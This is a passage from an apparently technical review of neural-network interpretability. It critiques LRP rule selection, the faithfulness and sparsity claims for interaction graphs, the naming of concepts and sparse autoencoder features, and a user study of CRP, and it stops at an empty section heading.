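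In practice, researchers often choose LRP rules by testing them. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) examines transformers trained on data from individual cells. It alters inputs in order of relevance to see which explanations best match the models' behaviour, and uses the same test to choose a combination of LRP rules for each model. LRP beat integrated gradients, gradient times input and attention rollout (which combines attention weights across layers) on all the models, but neither of two competing rules for attention was always best. Testing is a reasonable way to choose rules when theory offers so little guidance. However, a good score on the test used to select the rules is weaker evidence than a good score on a separate test, and it may not carry over to another model.

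## Does reproducing a model's outputs show which concepts it uses?

LRP's rules have no secure theoretical basis, whereas for interactions there is an exact theorem that the full graph reproduces a network's output on every masked version of an input. But the theorem holds for any function, including one with no underlying logic, so it is not enough to support Ren and colleagues' conclusion that the graph encodes the same logic as the network.

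### Why the outputs always match

An input with n parts has 2ⁿ masked versions, counting the original. According to the theorem, every set S of visible parts satisfies

v(x_S) = Σ w_T, summed over every subset T of S

This works because there is exactly one effect for each output. With everything masked, only the effect of the empty set is included, so it must equal the output. Making x₁ visible adds one new effect, which equals the change in the output. Every larger set also adds one new effect, which can always be chosen to match the output for that set.

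The first eight digits of pi can therefore stand in for a network's outputs on three inputs:

| Inputs kept | "Output" | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 |
| x₁ | 1 | −2 |
| x₂ | 4 | 1 |
| x₃ | 1 | −2 |
| x₁, x₂ | 5 | 3 |
| x₁, x₃ | 9 | 10 |
| x₂, x₃ | 2 | 0 |
| All | 6 | −7 |

With x₁ and x₃ visible, the effects add up to 3 − 2 − 2 + 10 = 9, the required output. The 10 is the joint effect of x₁ and x₃, but the outputs are digits of pi, so matching them isn't enough to show that x₁ and x₃ form a concept.

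Allowing OR interactions makes matching even easier, because there are then twice as many effects as outputs. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024) proved in *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs* that the outputs match no matter how a researcher divides those outputs between AND and OR. They therefore don't accept matching as sufficient evidence that the interactions are faithful.

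Quanshi Zhang's group had already raised the objection itself. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?*, warned that the effects might be "just a mathematical transformation" of the output. They proposed looking for properties that the theorem doesn't guarantee, such as whether a few interactions are enough to explain each output and whether the same ones recur in other inputs and other networks.

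### The unfaithfulness score

Ren and colleagues also compared their graph with other methods using a score they call unfaithfulness. For each masked version, they add up the effects of all the combinations still visible, subtract the total from the network's output and square the difference. The score is the average of these squares over all masked versions. To score LRP, they treat each input's relevance as its effect and assume there are no joint effects.

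On networks trained on three sets of tabular data, LRP's unfaithfulness ranged from 155 to 580 million. The graph's was never more than a few billionths. The small network from the earlier sections shows where this gap comes from:

| Inputs kept | Output | LRP (0 and 5) | Shapley values (0.5 and 4.5) | Interactions (0, 4 and 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
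| x₂ | 4 | 5 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Both | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unfaithfulness | | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |

No pair of numbers could score zero here, because the numbers for x₁ and x₂ would have to be 0 and 4 but add up to 5. The graph scores zero because it has a third number, which the formula sets to the missing 1. The graph's near-zero scores therefore follow from the theorem, apart from rounding error, and a graph built from unrelated numbers, such as the digits of pi, would score just as well.

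LRP's large scores are more informative because they show that summing relevances can predict a network's output very poorly when inputs are masked. But LRP divides up one output, and its rules aren't designed to predict others.

### Functions with known answers

Explaining a function whose combinations are already known is a better test. Ren and colleagues used formulas such as

y = x₁x₃ + x₃x₄x₅ + x₄x₆

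where every input is 0 or 1, so the true combinations are the three products. They took the same number of strongest interactions from the graph, then divided the number of combinations on both lists by the number on either list. Finding two of the three would score 0.5, because the two lists would share two combinations out of four. On two collections of formulas, the graph scored 1.00. The Shapley interaction index, an older measure of joint effects, scored 0.61 on one and 0.99 on the other.

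A perfect score is inevitable for a sum of products like this one, because the interaction effects are just the coefficients. Ren and colleagues therefore also trained networks to imitate And-Or formulas they had written. The graph scored 0.97 for a five-layer network and 0.98 for a similar one with skip connections, compared with 0.87 and 0.90 for the Shapley interaction index. The graph thus still closely matched the formulas' combinations despite small training errors.

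However, the known answer describes the formula, and a network can compute the same formula in different ways. These two small networks both output 1 when x₁ and x₃ are both 1, and 0 otherwise:

Network A: ReLU(x₁ + x₃ − 1)

Network B: ½x₁ + ½x₃ − ½ReLU(x₁ − x₃) − ½ReLU(x₃ − x₁)

Network A has a unit that is active only when both inputs are present. In network B, each ReLU unit detects one input without the other, so both units are inactive when the inputs appear together. Both networks have the same graph, with a single interaction of 1 between x₁ and x₃, and it would score perfectly for both. To tell the networks apart, a researcher has to examine their units or intervene on them, for example by activation patching.

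### How few interactions are enough

Reproducing eight outputs taken from the digits of pi required seven nonzero effects. If a few dozen effects can reproduce a network's 1,024 outputs, one for each way of masking ten inputs, the network must respond to masking in a fairly orderly way.

Zhang and colleagues (2026) found this in every model they tested. They tested four image classifiers on 1,000 photographs, language models of up to 14 billion parameters on 100 sentences, and a 3D shape classifier on 100 motorbikes. The average number of strong interactions per input ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across models, out of about 2,000 possible AND and OR interactions for images and text and about 1,000 for 3D shapes. Larger models did not have noticeably more strong interactions than smaller ones.

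Zhang and colleagues then kept only the 100 strongest interactions and added a constant to make up for the rest. Together, these accounted for 99.7% of the variation in output across the masked versions (R² = 0.997). This is a finding about the models, unlike the full graph's perfect match.

The fitting step helps because it minimizes the total effect and tolerates small errors. But no fit could reproduce 1,024 unrelated numbers to within 2% using only about 80 effects.

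Adjusting the baseline values also simplifies the graph a little. Ren and colleagues describe this as the safest way to get a simpler graph, because the full graph matches the outputs exactly whatever the baseline values are. For the same reason, matching the outputs can't show which baseline values are right. In the small network, raising one baseline value removed the joint effect, but the graphs before and after both have an unfaithfulness of zero. In one of their experiments, the baseline values could move at most a tenth of a standard deviation from each input's average, so the adjustment is unlikely to explain most of the sparsity there.

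A more serious problem is that different sparse graphs can fit the same network. Chen and colleagues explained BERT's output on one sentence twice, changing only the initial values of the fit. When they compared the 100 strongest AND interactions from the two runs, and did the same for OR, the lists overlapped by only 21%. They attribute this to separate local minima, but the total effect is a convex function of the fitted values, so all local minima are equally good. Either many solutions tie for the sparsest, or the fit stopped early. In both cases, a list of the concepts the network uses should not change by almost four-fifths between runs.

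One remedy is to fit several networks together and favor interactions that the networks share. For each interaction, the main part of the penalty counts only the largest effect across the networks. If two networks each have an effect of 2 for the same interaction, this part is 2, but if the effects are for different interactions, it is 4. The shared interactions are probably more reliable as a result, but agreement between the networks is weaker evidence when the method is designed to produce it.

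The boundaries of a concept also depend partly on what researchers count as one input. For language models, Zhang and colleagues selected meaningful phrases by hand and treated each one as a single input. If someone treats x₁ and x₂ in the pi table as one input, their separate effects of −2 and 1 and their joint effect of 3 add up to a single effect of 2, and the graph no longer shows the combination. Likewise, if "take it easy" is one input, the graph can't show whether its meaning depends on all three words.

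### What the sparsity proofs establish

The group has also tried to prove that trained networks should have few strong interactions. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, assume three things about a network:

- No interaction involves more than a certain number of inputs.
- On average, the output never falls as more inputs become visible.
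- On average, the output doesn't collapse when inputs are masked. If a fraction f of the visible inputs remains, at least fᵖ of the output remains, for some constant p.

If p is 1, for example, masking half of the inputs leaves at least half of the output. In three language models, p was about 0.9 to 1.5. The proof gave average upper limits of 184 to 293 strong interactions per sentence, out of 1,024 possible. The models had about 29 to 51. Between 84.5% and 89.9% of sentences met the second condition. Sentences that didn't meet it had more strong interactions, 43 to 80 on average, but still far fewer than 1,024, so the condition isn't necessary for sparsity.

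Zhang and colleagues reduced the assumptions to two. The average output must rise as more inputs become visible, and it must do so smoothly, so that the gain from one more input doesn't change abruptly. The limit is then

number of strong interactions ≤ M / (η · ε)

M is the smallest total effect that could produce the average outputs, and an interaction counts as strong if its effect is larger than ε. η is the fraction of the total effect that remains after positive and negative interactions involving the same number of inputs cancel out. If the average output rises in a straight line from 0 to 1, M is about 1. With ε at 0.02 and η at 0.25, the limit is then 200. The average η was 0.247 for image classifiers and 0.376 for language models.

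Zhang and colleagues measured η but did not derive it, which leaves a large gap in the argument. Suppose researchers take a network that meets both conditions and, for each number of visible inputs, raise some of its outputs at random and lower others by the same total. The averages stay the same, so the altered network still meets both conditions, but the noise produces effects for nearly every combination. The difference shows up only in η, which can't be calculated without the interactions themselves. The two conditions therefore make sparsity likely only if the effects don't cancel much, which researchers have to check for each model.

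The proof also doesn't show how a network works inside, because it uses only the average outputs. Zhang and colleagues see this as a strength, since the result applies to any architecture. But it applies equally to a lookup table that stores all 1,024 outputs instead of computing them.

Sparsity also depends on describing the network with AND and OR. Ren, Gao and colleagues give several examples of functions without sparse interactions. One outputs 1 when an odd number of inputs is visible and −1 when the number is even. Every combination of inputs then has an effect, and its size doubles with each input added to the combination. With ten inputs, there are 1,024 effects, the largest of which has a size of 1,024, even though the rule can be stated in one sentence. They reply that this isn't typical of classification, which is fair. Still, a network could use a simple concept that takes a very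 long list of interactions to describe.

Zhang and colleagues accept that other representations are possible. They also say that an explanation by interactions isn't fully equivalent to the function the network computes, and that the "phrases" found this way may differ from human intuition.

### Whether the same interactions recur

A concept should be useful for more than one input. Li and Zhang listed the interactions that were most often strong within a class, and found that a list of 30 to 100 usually covered more than 60% to 80% of each input's strong interactions. When they compared pairs of networks trained for the same task, 50% to 95% of one network's strong interactions were also strong in the other, depending on the threshold, compared with less than 5% for randomly chosen combinations.

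In their most informative experiment, they trained networks to work out a location from wifi signals after mislabeling some examples or adding noise to the measurements. As the errors increased, a list of the same length covered fewer of the strong interactions, although the effects still added up to the output. Whether interactions recur therefore depends on what a network has learned, so recurrence is much better evidence than matching the output.

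Zhang and colleagues found that a list of 100 interactions covered 83.0% of the strong interactions in 50 photographs of people wearing glasses, and 68.7% in 100 motorbike images. Each face or motorbike had nine labelled parts, which allow about 1,000 interactions, so a random list would cover about 10%. The figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the lists seem to come from the same images used to measure coverage. The network combined parts in recurring ways, but people had already marked those parts, so it didn't discover "left eye" or "front wheel" as a concept.

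To test whether interactions carry over to new training data, Zhang and colleagues trained two VGG-16 networks on separate halves of one image collection. The two networks shared more than 70% of the positive effect for single inputs, but only about 33% for combinations of six. In a long training run, small combinations strengthened first, and larger ones grew later as the network began to overfit. This supports the idea that small combinations represent more general knowledge. However, the networks agreed most on single inputs, which aren't combinations, so agreement was greatest where interactions add least to an ordinary attribution.

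Networks trained on the same data can still differ in their interactions. Ren and colleagues trained pairs of five-layer networks from different random weights and compared the strengths of all their interactions on a scale from 0 to 1. The similarity was only 0.25 to 0.38 on three datasets. It rose to between 0.47 and 0.63 with adversarial training, in which a network also learns from inputs slightly altered to mislead it. These figures are lower than Li and Zhang's partly because they include weak interactions, which Li and Zhang left out.

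Lou and colleagues gave the same prompts to pairs of language models and counted an interaction as shared if both models had it with the same sign. For pairs of relatively advanced models, such as Qwen3-8B and LLaMA3-8B, shared interactions accounted for 61% to 77% of the score. Older models, such as BERT-large and Falcon-7B, had less in common with the others.

But each prediction had only 2 to 22 shared interactions, and 58 to 78 that belonged to one model alone. The percentages are high partly because positive and negative unshared interactions cancel out before the comparison. Suppose the shared interactions add up to 2, while the unshared ones add up to 6 on the positive side and −5 on the negative side. The unshared interactions then count as only 1, and the measure is 2 / (2 + 1), or 67%, although the unshared effects are more than five times as large in total. Lou and colleagues regard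 the unshared interactions as similar to noise, which would mean that most of the interactions in each explanation are noise.

The agreement may also have increased because the researchers explained a token that both models ranked highly and followed Chen and colleagues' method for extracting interactions, which can favor interactions that the models share. Quanshi Zhang co-wrote all these studies, so replication by other groups would strengthen the case for recurring interactions.

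Even perfect agreement would not show that two models work the same way inside. If a researcher fixes the baseline values and uses only AND interactions, a model's outputs on the masked versions of an input completely determine its interactions. Two models with the same outputs on every masked version must therefore have the same interactions, as networks A and B do. The evidence on recurrence supports the claim that trained networks often respond to certain combinations of inputs in similar ways, but it does not establish that these combinations are the concepts a network uses.

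### Different tests favour different explanations

Part of the disagreement is about what "faithful" means. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proved that three common tests of faithfulness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Infidelity measures how badly an attribution predicts the change in the model's score when inputs change. Sufficiency measures how far the score falls when only the most important inputs remain, and comprehensiveness measures how far it falls when those inputs are removed.

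Their example has four inputs and a score of 20. Removing one input at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1 respectively. Here is how three explanations perform, with the two highest-rated inputs counting as the most important:

| Attributions | Top two inputs | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
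| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation does best on one test. The first has perfect infidelity because it gives the exact effect of removing each input alone. But inputs 1 and 2 alone give a score of only 1, so this explanation ranks last on sufficiency. Removing inputs 3 and 4 leaves only this low-scoring pair, so the third explanation ranks first on comprehensiveness.

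Shanklin and colleagues compare eight such criteria and argue that none is correct for every purpose. Faithfulness requires an explanation to be accurate about the model, but it doesn't determine what the explanation claims. They discuss attributions and lists of important inputs, not interactions, and all eight criteria use only the model's scores. They also mention a stricter view, that an explanation is faithful only if the model's internal computation runs through it. A sparse interaction graph can do very well on score-based criteria without meeting this stricter standard.

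In their example of a refused loan, the choice of standard affects which reasons the applicant is given. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise the log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments raise them by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5. The Shapley value splits the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the missed payments and the inquiries. Correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would help the applicant more, because it would remove the whole 4. An interaction graph would show this joint effect, but the lender would still have to decide which two reasons to print.

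## Do the names given to concepts fit what the model detects?

Explaining a prediction by concepts means claiming both that a unit or a combination of inputs mattered to the prediction and that a certain word describes it. If channel 274 contributed 5% of the score for "dog", that figure stays the same whether a person calls the channel "fur", "brown texture" or "paws". The two claims therefore need separate tests, such as switching the channel off to check its importance and showing the network new pictures of fur to check its name.

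### Where the names come from

Each approach gets its names from a different source:

| Approach | Source of the name | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| CRP | A person looks at example images | The examples have several things in common |
| Part graph | A person marks the part in a few photographs | The name covers the part, but not the thousands of latent patterns below it |
| Interactions | The words or image regions that researchers chose as inputs | The list of inputs is exact, but its joint meaning is a person's interpretation |
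| Sparse autoencoder features | Usually a language model reads text that activates the feature | The model supplies a name even if none fits |

Even when the exact inputs are known, as with "take", "it" and "easy", the formula gives only a number for their joint effect. A person supplies the meaning "calm down", but the three words could have the same effect because the phrase was common in one class of training text.

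Sparse autoencoders have too many features for people to name by hand. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, named 36,864 features of the small language model SmolLM2. For each feature, they collected the 16 passages that activated it most and asked GPT5-mini for a short description. A single description fits only if the feature has one meaning. One feature's passages included the file extension "yml", the M in "M.V.P." and the words "eyes", "dry" and "nasal". GPT5-mini described these as short tokens resembling identifiers, which barely names a concept. Several other features got nearly identical descriptions, something like "decorative symbols that mark menus and lists".

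### One unit with several uses

A unit can serve different purposes for different classes. Achtibat and colleagues examined a photograph that VGG-16 had classified as "safe" (the kind with a lock) and found that a watermark contributed to the score. Filter 361 was among the most relevant filters there. The images that most strongly activated these filters suggested "white strokes", while the images chosen by relevance suggested "written characters". Filter 361 also helped the network recognise a puma by its whiskers and a spider's web by its threads.

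"Watermark" therefore describes what filter 361 does in the picture of the safe, but it is too narrow a name for the filter. Deleting the filter to stop the network from using watermarks might also make it worse at recognizing pumas. "Thin white lines" covers all these uses but is less helpful for explaining the prediction for the safe. CRP addresses the naming problem by choosing examples by relevance. This gives a name for one use at a time, so a filter may need a different name for each class.

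### Four filters that respond to buttons

The opposite problem arises when several units seem to fit the same name. Achtibat and colleagues grouped the filters in a late layer of VGG-16 by how similarly they activated on a set of example images. One group responded to typewriter and laptop keys, telephone buttons, round dials and, less obviously, roof shingles. A person might reasonably merge the whole group into one concept, "button".

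To find out whether the filters were redundant, the researchers studied four of them on pictures of remote controls and laptops. All four became active in partly the same places, but their relevance to the correct class was very different:

| Filter | What its examples show | Relevance to "remote control" | Relevance to "laptop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Round buttons | Positive | Negative |
| 94 | Round buttons and dials | Positive | Negative |
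| 357 | Rows of keyboard keys | Negative | Positive |
| 446 | Both round and angular buttons | Zero or slightly negative | Zero or slightly negative |

Round buttons counted as evidence for a remote control and against a laptop, and keyboard keys did the reverse. Filter 446 was active in both kinds of picture but contributed almost nothing to either class's score. It was highly relevant to a third class, "typewriter keyboard".

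"Button" fits what activates all four filters, but it hides the distinction that the network uses. If their relevances to "remote control" were 3, 2, −4 and 0, a merged "button" concept would have a relevance of just 1, and an explanation might leave it out as unimportant. Researchers often treat a group of units as one concept when the concept is spread over several units, but this example shows that similar activations aren't a sufficient reason to group them. Researchers should also check that the units have similar relevance to the classes they want to explain.

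The signs in the table depend on LRP's rules, but an intervention would give independent evidence. If filter 357 counts against "remote control", switching it off should raise that class's score.

### Replacing the person with a model

Several of the researchers behind CRP later automated the naming. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, collect about 30 images that strongly activate a channel and use CRP to crop each one to the relevant part. A model such as CLIP turns the crops into vectors, which lie close to the vectors of texts with a similar meaning. The average of the crops' vectors represents the channel, and each candidate name gets the score

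score = similarity(name, channel) − similarity(empty label, channel)

SemanticLens leaves a channel unnamed if no name scores above zero, and a person can then look at it. However, it chooses its examples by activation, a practice Achtibat and colleagues had criticised.

In the image classifier ResNet50v2, more than 100 channels matched "dog", while none matched the cattle breeds Angus or Hereford. The researchers found channels for palm trees, watermarks and Indian people among those that were relevant to "ox" but fitted no name on the list. Indian people often appear in the training pictures ploughing with oxen. To test whether such things affected the classifier, the researchers generated pictures without an ox. Pictures of just a person, a palm tree or a cart got much lower "ox" scores than real pictures of oxen, but when all three appeared together, "ox" was among the top five answers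 more than half the time. This shows that the combination affects the classifier's answers, but not that it does so through the channels with those names.

A set of well-named channels can still be incomplete. In one layer of a melanoma classifier, Dreyer and colleagues found 40 channels, out of 512, that responded to rulers, plasters, reddened skin and similar distractions. After they removed all 40, adding a red tint to the pictures still lowered accuracy on lesions other than melanoma by over 20%. Even if "red skin" was the right name for the channels they removed, others must also have carried information about redness. It is also puzzling that accuracy fell, because the "red skin" channel had counted towards the non-melanoma class, so more red should have helped with those lesions. Perhaps the network responds differently to a tint over the whole picture than to reddened skin.

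SemanticLens also measures whether a channel has several meanings. It divides the example images into two clusters and subtracts the similarity of the clusters from 1. If one cluster shows cars and the other lizards, and their similarity is 0.3, the channel scores 0.7. In studies with more than 200 participants, this measure and two related ones had correlations above 0.74 with people's judgements. But the measure can detect only meanings that appear in the examples. If all the examples for filter 361 showed written characters, the filter would get a low score even though the model also uses it for whiskers.

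### When the examples share the wrong thing

Cats like to sit in cartons, so the images that most activate a "carton" unit may be full of cats, and an automatic method may name the unit "cat". Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, reduce such errors by finding a counterexample for each image. This is the most similar image in the dataset for which the unit's activation is below average, such as a cat without a carton. They then subtract what the two images have in common:

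adjusted vector = p − γ · (p · n) · n

p is the vector of the image that activates the unit, n is the vector of the counterexample, both have length 1, and γ sets how much to subtract. Suppose the directions for "carton" and "cat" are perpendicular, and the vector for a picture of a cat in a carton is 0.6 "carton" plus 0.8 "cat", which is closer to "cat". If the counterexample is purely "cat" and γ is 1, the subtraction removes the 0.8 "cat" and leaves only "carton". In practice the two directions overlap a little, so subtracting the full "cat" component would also remove some of "carton", and a smaller γ may work better.

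Bouanani and colleagues test a unit's name by giving it to an image generator and measuring how strongly the unit responds to the generated pictures. They also check whether the unit responds more to these than to random pictures, and whether its activation on real photographs rises with another model's estimate of how well the name fits. They report that counterexamples improved the names for both everyday photographs and skin lesions. The tests with generated pictures would catch a unit that detects cartons but is named "cat", because most pictures of cats have no carton. They might miss a unit that detects spiderwebs but is named "spider", another of the paper's examples, if the generator usually draws the web as well.

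### Testing a name on all the inputs

People who judge names usually see only the images that activate a unit most. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that this can't show whether every image matching the name activates the unit. Suppose a collection of 1,000 images includes 100 of animals, 10 of which show dogs, and a unit is active only for the dogs. "Animal" fits all 10 of the unit's top images, so a person would rate it highly. But across the whole collection, the unit's activity has a correlation of only 0.30 with the presence of an animal, compared with 1 for the presence of a dog.

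Oikarinen and colleagues therefore measure the correlation across all images, but having three people label a whole dataset for one name would cost about $600. Labeling mistakes are also a serious problem for rare concepts. The study's raters were wrong about 13% of the time. At that rate, a rater looking for the 10 dogs among 1,000 images would find about nine and wrongly mark about 129 other images.

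They reduced the cost of their study from an estimated $108,000 to $720 by combining two methods. First, they mostly showed people images that were likely to affect the correlation, such as those that strongly activated the unit and probably contained the concept. Second, they combined the ratings with a prior estimate of how likely the concept was to be present, so a single mistaken "yes" counted for less.

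They then compared popular naming methods on two vision models. The best was Linear Explanations, which describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat. It outperformed newer methods that use language models to write a description. For units that respond to several things, a weighted list may be more accurate than any single phrase.

### What makes a feature active

Learned features are meant to solve the problem of units with several meanings, but people can misread them too. In a vision transformer, attention mixes information between image patches, so the patch where a feature is most active may not contain what activated it. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the layers of a CLIP model and used AttnLRP to trace each feature's activation back to the image patches that caused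 it.

One feature was most active on a patch of floor in the background, but the relevance pointed to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. The feature responded only when pills appeared with a frowning face. Han and colleagues call it "Despair", a name the most active patch alone would not suggest. "Spilled pills with a frowning face" fits the evidence better, since the feature might not respond to other signs of despair.

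The method was tested by restoring patches to a blank image in order of importance and measuring how quickly the feature became active again. Patches chosen by attribution restored the activation much better than patches chosen by where the feature was active, and AttnLRP did better than integrated gradients, plain gradients and a method based on Shapley values. This result doesn't depend on the disputed theory behind LRP, although a mostly blank image is an unusual input.

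The problem affects a minority of features. Han and colleagues checked the first 100 features in each layer by hand. Few features before layer 9 had active patches that were far from their causes, and the share peaked at about 14% in layer 22.

### What a feature does

A feature's name usually describes when the feature is active, which may be a poor guide to its effect on the model. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, instead worked out features' effects from language models' weights. Multiplying a feature's decoder direction by the weights that produce the model's output gives every token a score, showing which ones the feature makes more likely to come next. One feature in Gemma-2-9B, for example, favoured "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled".

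Liu and Deng counted a feature as semantic if its top ten tokens were similar in spelling and in the model's representation, and if its scores were concentrated on a few tokens. On average across layers, 24.0% of features met all three conditions in Gemma-2-2B and 25.6% in Gemma-2-9B. These figures depend on the thresholds, which they set at the median values of one layer about two-thirds of the way through each model. A language model given the same token lists, but not the results, mostly produced the same classifications (Cohen's kappa averaged 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

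They also switched off 100 semantic features in each layer they tested and compared each with a non-semantic feature of similar size that was active at the same position. In 88% to 100% of the pairs, depending on the layer and model, removing the semantic feature had a larger effect on its top token's score. The median effects were 0.8 to 7.1 for the semantic features and 0.02 to 0.13 for the others.

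The remaining three-quarters may still be meaningful. A feature could represent something that no group of similar tokens expresses, such as a sarcastic tone. Others may mainly control attention. Liu and Deng identified features that change which parts of the text the model attends to when processing a token. Removing one altered the next layer's attention by a median of at least 43 times as much as removing a comparison feature. A name based on the text where such a feature is active could describe that text accurately but not describe what the feature does.

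*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) tests autoencoders on artificial data whose true features are known. A learned feature's decoder direction can match a true feature perfectly even if the encoder never activates the learned feature when the true one is present. Besides comparing directions, the paper therefore switches each learned feature off and on to see whether the matching true feature, and no other, changes.

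### Checking concepts one at a time

A model can use one concept as its name suggests and another much less reliably. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 40 photographs of retinas, ten from each of four public datasets. The models were MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, and Qwen2.5-VL, which gave a written answer to a fixed question about each image. For both models, the concepts were lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye.

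The researchers divided each photograph into about seven regions and blacked out different combinations of them, making 50 versions per photograph. If "lesion" really refers to lesions, covering more of the lesions should change the model's response for "lesion" more. They measured faithfulness as the correlation between these two quantities. The table gives the range over the four datasets, with the number of statistically significant results in brackets:

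| Concept | MedSAM | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Lesions | 0.41 to 0.62 (2 of 4) | 0.18 to 0.45 (0 of 4) |
| Blood vessels | 0.13 to 0.50 (0 of 4) | 0.58 to 0.71 (4 of 4) |
| Optic disc | 0.31 to 0.49 (1 of 4) | 0.17 to 0.38 (0 of 4) |

Qwen2.5-VL was clearly more faithful for vessels, and MedSAM was usually more faithful for lesions, a difference that a single average for each model would have hidden. However, vessels spread across most of the retina, so covering more of them largely means covering more of the image. The high correlations for vessels may therefore partly show that Qwen2.5-VL responds to how much of the image is blacked out.

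Mollapour and colleagues also added irrelevant marks to the photographs. With a hospital logo added, MedSAM's explanations for vessels overlapped with its original explanations by only 0.25 to 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its explanations for the optic disc overlapped by at least 0.91 on three datasets but by 0.45 on the fourth. These tests examine the models' answers, so they can't show whether any internal unit is correctly named "vessel". The researchers acknowledge that the tests also don't prove that a concept caused an answer.

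### Features that change with the random seed

If a feature is something the model itself uses, a second autoencoder trained on the same activations should find it again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random initial weights. They matched each feature in one autoencoder with its best counterpart in the other, and counted it as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder directions. The autoencoders shared 42% of their features when trained on Pythia-160M, and 30% when trained on Llama 3 8B with 131,000 features each.

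Some of the unshared features had convincing names. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1 when a language model used it to predict which passages would activate the feature. Its closest counterpart in the second autoencoder responded to single characters inside longer words. The two descriptions name different things, and a single training run would have shown only one of them. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a set of features is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses.

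Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more reassuring results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2 and compared features only by their decoder directions. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Descriptions of unstable features often referred to fragments of words, while those of stable features more often mentioned phrases.

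Individual unstable features rarely reappeared across runs, but together they covered much the same region of the activations in every run. A name for one of these features may therefore describe how a particular run divided the region rather than anything in the model. It would be safer to name the region as a whole, if a person can find a word for it.

Convincing names aren't enough to show that a model has learned the concepts they describe. In a control experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Automatic descriptions of the autoencoders' features could still score highly, because even random weights respond differently to different words. But very few of those features reappeared across runs, so checking for stability catches a failure that testing the descriptions alone can miss.

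The choice of autoencoder also affects how stable the features are. An older type that penalises total activity had almost no unstable features, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately than the TopK type used in the main experiment. Gerasimov and colleagues largely avoided this trade-off by pooling features from several runs, removing near-duplicates and building a new autoencoder from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary TopK autoencoder. Someone who repeats the analysis is therefore more likely to find the same features, though each feature's name still has to be tested.

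## Do concept explanations help people find a model's errors?

Even when a concept matters to a prediction and is named correctly, it may not help people notice the model's mistake, so researchers have to test this in experiments with people. In 2022, Achtibat and colleagues tested whether CRP helps ordinary users notice that an image classifier relies on something irrelevant.

### Spotting a black border

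Researchers trained two VGG-16 networks to classify photographs. In the first network's training set, only pictures from 30 randomly chosen classes had a thick black border, so the network learned to treat the border as evidence for those classes. In the second network's training set, every picture had the border, so it didn't help tell classes apart. Both networks then classified new pictures, all with borders. Cropping out the border lowered the class score by an average of 31.2% in the first network and 0.3% in the second. The researchers therefore knew whether the border had mattered, which is rare in tests of explanations.

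The participants were 125 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, with 25 assigned to each of five explanation methods. Each person saw 14 explanations, seven from each network, and judged, yes or no, whether the border had affected the prediction. They also rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation.

With CRP, participants were right 89.1% of the time when the border had affected the prediction and 72.6% of the time when it had not. With Grad-CAM, the figures were 74.9% and 52.6%. With integrated gradients, they were 53.7% and 49.7%, about what guessing would give. The table includes LRP and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values by masking regions of the image:

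| Explanation | Correct answers | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRP | 80.9% | 76.1% | 64.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 63.7% | 70.5% | 64.9% |
| SHAP | 58.3% | 74.2% | 67.7% |
| LRP | 56.6% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| Integrated gradients | 51.7% | 77.0% | 70.7% |

CRP's lead in accuracy over every other method was statistically significant. But confidence did not track accuracy, since the people who did worst were the most confident. Clarity ratings were an even poorer guide to accuracy, since the three methods that helped people most were rated the least clear. CRP was rated lowest, just below Grad-CAM. Achtibat and colleagues suspect that CRP gave some participants too much to take in.

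LRP's developers had once advised researchers to ask users which explanations they find easiest to understand. In this study, that advice would have favoured LRP's own heatmaps, although people did little better than chance with them. The same caution applies to studies that ask people only for ratings. For *FaCT* (2025), 38 people judged whether a network's concepts were interpretable; some saw each concept with heatmaps and others saw it without. Their judgements can show whether a concept makes sense to people, but not whether they can use it to catch an error.

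### What the CRP group saw

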